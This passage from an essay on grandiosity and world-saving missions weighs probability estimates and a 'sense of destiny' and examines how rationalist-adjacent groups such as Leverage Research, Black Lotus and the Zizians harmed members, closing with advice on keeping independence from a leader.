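Pat also asks Yudkowsky to name the things that have to go right, and estimates the chance of each: 80 per cent that he stays enthusiastic, 50 per cent that he writes fast enough, 25 per cent that the story comes out as he imagines it, and 50 per cent that he learns quickly enough to fix his weaknesses. The product is 5 per cent, before Pat has considered the readers. Yudkowsky calls this a trick. The factors depend on each other, since an enthusiastic writer writes faster, and the novel could succeed even if one of them failed. People also tend to give a middling probability to anything you ask about, so you can make the product as low as you like by asking about more things. He cites a finding that even experienced car mechanics give electrical faults a higher total probability when asked about batteries, alternators and spark plugs separately.

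This objection also applies to the newcomer in the earlier example, whose estimate of her research programme's chance of success fell from 1 per cent to one in a million when she counted all six steps. If the first AI company rejects her method, she might persuade a second, and her estimate of one in ten for that step may not include this possibility. She should still write the steps down, because she had forgotten four of them. Yudkowsky himself thinks it can be wise to list possible failures and decide in advance how to handle them. But she should treat the product of her six estimates as a warning that her first figure was too high, not as a measurement of her chances.

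One reader of the dialogue tried to work out what Pat and Maude were right to defend. He imagined a party where everyone gathers round a man describing the wonderful book he is going to write, while people who have finished good books stand alone. Promises are easy to make and can always sound better than finished work, so the people who finished their books have some reason to be annoyed. He also recalled a meetup where a scientist described how much published research is unreliable, in front of a newcomer who seemed to believe in psychic energy. He feared she would conclude that she could ignore science altogether.

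Another reader thought the right answer to "What makes you think you're good enough?" is silence, because you will either succeed or fail, and failing doesn't harm anyone else as long as you aren't conning people out of resources. Someone replied that silence doesn't work if the person asking is a potential donor. Together they identified a sensible limit to Yudkowsky's argument. He needed nobody's permission to write a novel in his spare time, but a person who asks others to fund him, move into his house or leave their careers for him owes them reasons they can check.

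Modesty also has drawbacks. After finishing the dialogue, one reader realised he had never let himself estimate whether his own ideas would work. When he did, he decided he had been an idiot to neglect them for so long.

### What a sense of destiny is worth

Suppose 10,000 people set out to save the world and one of them will prove pivotal. That person feels certain of their own role from the start, and so do 5 per cent of the others, or about 500 people. Someone who feels certain therefore has about a 1 in 501 chance, or 0.2 per cent, of being the pivotal one.

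The feeling is some evidence, because it raises his chance twentyfold, from 0.01 per cent to about 0.2 per cent, but that is still far from certainty. His chance would reach even 50 per cent only if no more than one of the other 9,999 people shared the feeling. Anything that spreads the feeling without making people more capable, as the "aura of destiny" exercise might, makes it weaker evidence. If 20 per cent of the others felt certain, his chance would fall to 0.05 per cent.

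A result that other people can check, even a modest one, can be much stronger evidence of being pivotal than a feeling of certainty. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pivotal person has an even chance of solving, early on, some problem that has defeated the experts, while only one in 1,000 of those who wrongly believe they are pivotal does so. A person who feels certain and has solved such a problem then has about a 50 per cent chance of being pivotal.

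For each of the 501, the work may still be well worth doing on a 0.2 per cent chance of success if failure harms nobody. But the others feel just as sure, so none of them can reasonably ask the rest to take orders because of that feeling.

### Being the one who saves the world

Kaj Sotala's LessWrong essay *The curse of identity* (2011) describes how easily wanting the world saved can turn into mainly wanting to be the kind of person who saves it. He gives three examples from his own life.

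When he started university in Finland in 2006, he believed that advanced AI was the most important thing facing humanity, and he wanted to be able to help. He took twice the recommended number of courses and taught himself to feel guilty whenever he relaxed. After a year or two he burned out, and his bachelor's degree took five years, the official time for a bachelor's and a master's together. He later helped found the Finnish Pirate Party and became its spokesman, although he writes far better than he talks and hates speaking to strangers on the phone. Reporters called wanting a statement ten seconds after he woke up. He thinks he noticeably harmed the party before handing most of the job to others.

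He narrowly avoided the third mistake. As a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, he helped Yudkowsky with a book, mostly by sitting next to him to make sure Yudkowsky wrote. The work made the fellow unhappy because anybody could have done it. Anna Salamon pointed out that this might be why he was useful, since many people would feel the same way and prefer to do something else.

In each case Sotala thought he was working for a cause, but he had unknowingly replaced that goal with doing work that would look impressive. Studying all day looks more dedicated than studying sensibly, and a spokesman seems more important than the person who drafts the press releases. He adds that trying to escape this motive can make things worse. Someone who notices his love of prestige may take only the humblest jobs to prove he doesn't care about it, and so still choose his work by how it makes him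 look.

One reader objected that burning out and harming your own party aren't prestigious, so Sotala had been bad even at seeking status. The reader suggested pursuing prestige and world-saving together, because fighting the wish for prestige would probably end badly. Another agreed and compared this to taxation, where a government that takes 10 per cent of a thriving economy collects more than one that takes everything and leaves people no reason to work. Sotala answered that his own idea of prestige had misled him, regardless of what other people admired. He had recently noticed that he was studying mathematics because Yudkowsky's circle valued it. Once he saw this, he let himself take easier courses and finish his master's degree.

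The essay rests on one man's interpretation of his own motives, and overwork or inexperience could explain the first two examples equally well. But it identifies a risk in Harry's speech. *Three more ways identity can be a curse*, a later LessWrong essay, describes the political scientist James March's distinction between choosing by comparing consequences and choosing by asking what a person like oneself would do. Harry wants Hermione to think about consequences, since all that matters is whether the girls are safe. But he frames it as a question of what a heroine would do, and someone who mainly wants to be a heroine could meet that standard without helping anybody.

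Someone who wants to save the world can test his motives by imagining that a stranger solves the problem tomorrow and never mentions him. If he feels mostly relief, he wanted the world saved. Most people would probably feel some disappointment too, which is a concern only if it would have led them to hinder the stranger.

### How a mission can close a group

A grandiose person with no followers mostly wastes his own time, but he can do more harm in a group that shares his opinion of himself. For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Ozy Brennan interviewed ten people who had been associated with various groups in or near the rationalist community, and also spoke to others who knew the community's early days. Brennan is a member of the community, and the interviewees included former partners and other people Brennan knew well. They were unusually frank, but so few interviews can't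 show how common harmful groups are. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, and some of these groups harmed nobody. One interviewee thought rationalists were no more dysfunctional than other people, but that their dysfunction was more interesting.

Urgency can help bind such a group. If humanity may soon die out, it seems pointless to be a nurse or a novelist. But many people lack the skills or the health to work on AI safety, and some of them attach themselves to any project that might help. Others become desperate to fix what holds them back, such as depression or procrastination, and will submit to almost anything that promises a cure.

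High stakes also make it hard to refuse demands. Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival that borrowed some of its ideas from a role-playing game about magicians. According to Brennan, its leader persuaded some people that he was a genius who would achieve fantastic things once he stopped being depressed. This seemed to mean that they should spend whatever time, money and emotional energy it took to make him better.

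Scepticism about such a man is not enough protection. Suppose a follower gives him only a 0.2 per cent chance of saving eight billion people, which is 16 million lives on average. If her evenings of sympathy raised that chance to 0.202 per cent, they would seem to save 160,000 people. No sacrifice of hers could outweigh that, so she needs limits that don't depend on the calculation. Brennan advises people to trust an abstract argument less the longer it gets, especially if it concludes that hurting somebody is fine or that nothing else matters.

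Rank is a second bond that holds these groups together. The leader of Black Lotus supposedly understood the group's ideas better than anyone else, which gave him much of his control over it. When humanity's survival is at stake, people may also rank each other by their importance to the mission. A follower who disagrees with the most important person, even just about money, can then look like a threat to everyone alive.

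Distrust of outsiders makes it harder to discover that the leader is wrong. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in several of these groups, told Brennan that rationalists often conclude that society thinks badly and that they must work things out for themselves, but some can't do it well. Those people end up deferring to somebody else, "but not to the typical authorities". The leader of Black Lotus explained away outsiders' choices as secretly selfish. If a follower objected to his behaviour, he asked several others about it. If three thought he was wrong and a fourth agreed with him, he sent the fourth to talk to the person who had complained.

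Secrecy can do similar damage, even if nobody plans it, when it keeps people who might object from learning how a group treats its members. Secrecy need not have this effect. MIRI, for example, kept most of its results private for strategic reasons.

### Leverage Research

Leverage Research was a nonprofit founded in 2011 to make the world much better by the most effective means it could find. Its staff lived and worked in shared houses, first in Brooklyn and then in Oakland. Their projects ranged from articles about the grand scope of human history to a cryptocurrency, but Leverage was best known for its research into how people think and how to make them more capable. The original organisation broke up in 2019, and a smaller one continued under the same name.

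The LessWrong post *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* set out basic facts that people who had mixed socially with Leverage already knew but nobody had collected in public. The writer denied wanting to discredit anyone. According to the EA Forum, Zoe Curzi published *My Experience with Leverage Research* on 13 October 2021. The LessWrong discussion page *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research* lists the replies and follow-ups, including the transcript of a conversation ten days later between Salamon and Geoff Anders, who led Leverage. In December, Leverage's former head of operations defended the organization in a long essay about attempting hard things.

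The most detailed allegations in Brennan's essay concern Leverage's psychological research. Staff drew charts of each other's beliefs and goals, based on a theory meant to explain the whole mind. They also practised "belief reporting", which meant firmly intending to tell the truth and then saying what they really believed. A person who reported that he didn't love his partner might end the relationship, even if he had only been irritated that day. Some sessions lasted six hours or more. One trainer who broke people down in these sessions couldn't sleep because her own had given her panic attacks.

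Researchers then began to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes demons, at first as a metaphor. Over time many came to see the occult as a real way to influence the subconscious, and by the end rival factions were fighting each other with rituals. Even deciding who should buy the groceries meant working around people's beliefs in magic.

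The interviewees said that everybody in the worst research groups was both a victim and a perpetrator, and they did not blame any one person. They said other groups stayed normal to the end. Each group kept its research secret from the rest, so the healthier ones couldn't see what was going wrong elsewhere, and some groups began to suspect sabotage. Experiences differed so much that one former member's angry account and another's warm one could both be accurate.

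The heroic mission probably contributed, since Brennan reports that researchers felt like some of the most important people who had ever lived. But this is Brennan's inference from interviews, and there are more ordinary explanations. Leverage gave its staff work, housing, meals and help in a mental health crisis, and most of them also found their friends and partners there. It disliked firing people, so it moved those who were suffering, or making others suffer, to other groups. Other rationalists at parties expected members to justify or apologise for Leverage, so members went to fewer parties.

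Leverage Research has acknowledged some of this. It says that after the break-up it introduced set working hours, clear roles and reporting lines, a separation between work and personal life, and much more public communication. Almost all of these are ordinary management practices. They suggest that an organisation can keep very large ambitions if its staff have regular hours and a life outside work.

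### The same beliefs with better results

Benton House, the rationalists' first group house, recruited talented young people for the same cause. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined. On tired mornings he told himself that the future of the universe depended on his getting out of bed and learning to program. He now thinks nobody could keep that up forever. But the people there helped him learn real skills, become less depressed and make his life more stable. He now works as a programmer and gives to AI safety and global health charities.

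Blume was as vulnerable as many members of the groups that went wrong, and he thought the stakes were at least as high. Brennan thinks the difference lay in how people spent their days. In the healthier groups, such as Benton House, members learned skills and played games that tested their judgment. In the unhealthy groups, they talked constantly about psychology and each other. One person remembered tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip meant you would later let your comrades down. Nobody can settle a question like that, whereas a programmer can check whether a program runs. The Leverage staff who built the cryptocurrency also did better than those who spent their time analysing one another.

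CFAR could have ended up like Leverage, because it also developed techniques for changing how people think. Brennan reports that it occasionally blurred the lines between teaching, managing staff and therapy. But it mostly tried new techniques on outside volunteers, for about an hour each, and dropped techniques that didn't seem to leave people happier and better off. Valentine's breakdown shows that such a setting still doesn't protect everyone.

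The comparison between good and bad groups is suggestive, but it can't show what caused the difference. People who are already unwell may prefer long conversations about their minds to building something, and groups that are falling apart may have more to talk about.

### The Zizians

The most serious case involves a loose group of vegan, anarchist transhumanists whom the press calls the Zizians. Brennan wrote in August 2025 that six violent deaths had links to the group. One of the dead was the main witness in a case against several members. At the time, his alleged killer seemed to have had little contact with the group's central figure beyond reading her blog. Only a court, not interviews with acquaintances, can decide who is guilty of these crimes.

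Brennan calls their explanation of the group speculative, because the group has no former members to interview and its current members have cut themselves off from old friends. Brennan believes the violence came from an obscure version of decision theory in which you should always escalate when somebody threatens you. Such a rule might deter people who know you follow it and are free to leave you alone, but it is disastrous against police officers, who can't walk away.

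That rule is different from heroic responsibility, and nothing in Harry's speech implies it. The connection with the ethos is looser. An interviewee who knew the group said that its beliefs gave members a story in which they mattered and could justifiably do strange things. Every action took on great meaning, so an argument about the dishes could seem about as serious as a gunfight with the police. Brennan also notes that the Sequences and HPMOR celebrated a lone hero who defies an uncaring world. In the 2025 LessWrong argument over heroic responsibility, one reader feared that if you urge everyone to do whatever they believe is good, an unstable person will hear it as a call to violence, and gave the Zizians as an example.

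This inference about influence is weak. Hundreds of thousands of people have read HPMOR and hardly any have hurt anybody, so reading it can't be more than a small part of the explanation. Brennan thinks isolation made the group's theories seem more plausible. Members also practised a technique that was supposed to let half the brain sleep while the other half stayed awake, which probably made it harder for them to reason. In the dysfunctional groups generally, many people had arrived with serious mental illness or a history of abuse, or had nowhere else to live, and in some groups there was heavy drug use. Any of these factors could cause harm even without a mission to save the world.

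Brennan suggests that rationalists should talk more about ethical injunctions, such as the one against murder. Yudkowsky's essays contain such injunctions, but a reader who wants to be a hero may remember the essays' defiance better than their rules.

### Heroes and their helpers

When Dixon-Luinenburg defended sidekicks, one reader felt a strong aversion to the whole discussion, which he traced to a fear that self-described heroes would exploit sidekicks. He worried most about people who know they aren't geniuses but believe geniuses are easy to recognise. Such people may feel that the only respectable thing left is to find a genius and serve him. The reader thought no real hero would tell a nurse to give up her job so that he would be slightly more likely to save the world.

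Dixon-Luinenburg replied that she craved being useful and didn't think this was unhealthy. She was always tempted to give too much, but she had the same problem at the hospital, where a nurse who can't refuse overtime may work 70 hours a week. In her limited experience, leaders were more often afraid of pushing their helpers too hard.

Another reader distinguished between working as an assistant, which stops at six o'clock, and *being* somebody's assistant at all hours. He told programmers to see themselves as selling their work to a company, and found that this ended some conflicts. Others disagreed. One had seen British bankers, who worked purely for money, drive themselves to depression and divorce. Somebody else pointed out that Frodo and Samwise took only about six months to destroy the ring, whereas a newcomer might give a leader her whole career.

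The most practical suggestion came from a reader who had recently left a relationship in which she had promised to help no matter what. She recommended helping someone only while the work serves a goal you share and they treat you well. She also advised writing down beforehand what you want and what you won't accept, because it is hard to judge this clearly once you are loyal to them.

A person can keep to such conditions only if she can leave. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many former members of dysfunctional groups, told Brennan that people can have very different experiences of the same organisation, and that a major difference is whether they felt secure enough to push back or leave. An assistant who rents her room from the leader, sees a therapist he chose and has no friends outside the project would lose her job, home, therapist and friends if she quarrelled with him. Brennan therefore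 advises people to keep their work, housing and therapy separate, and to have several friends who aren't rationalists.

Such groups can be hard to leave even when nobody stops members from going, because they may also do their members real good. One man had been stuck in a dead-end job for years when the leader of Black Lotus told him he was clever enough to run the camp's construction. He was soon working sixteen-hour days in charge of a dozen people, and found he was good at it. He told Brennan that the abuse was real, and that he had never felt so capable before.
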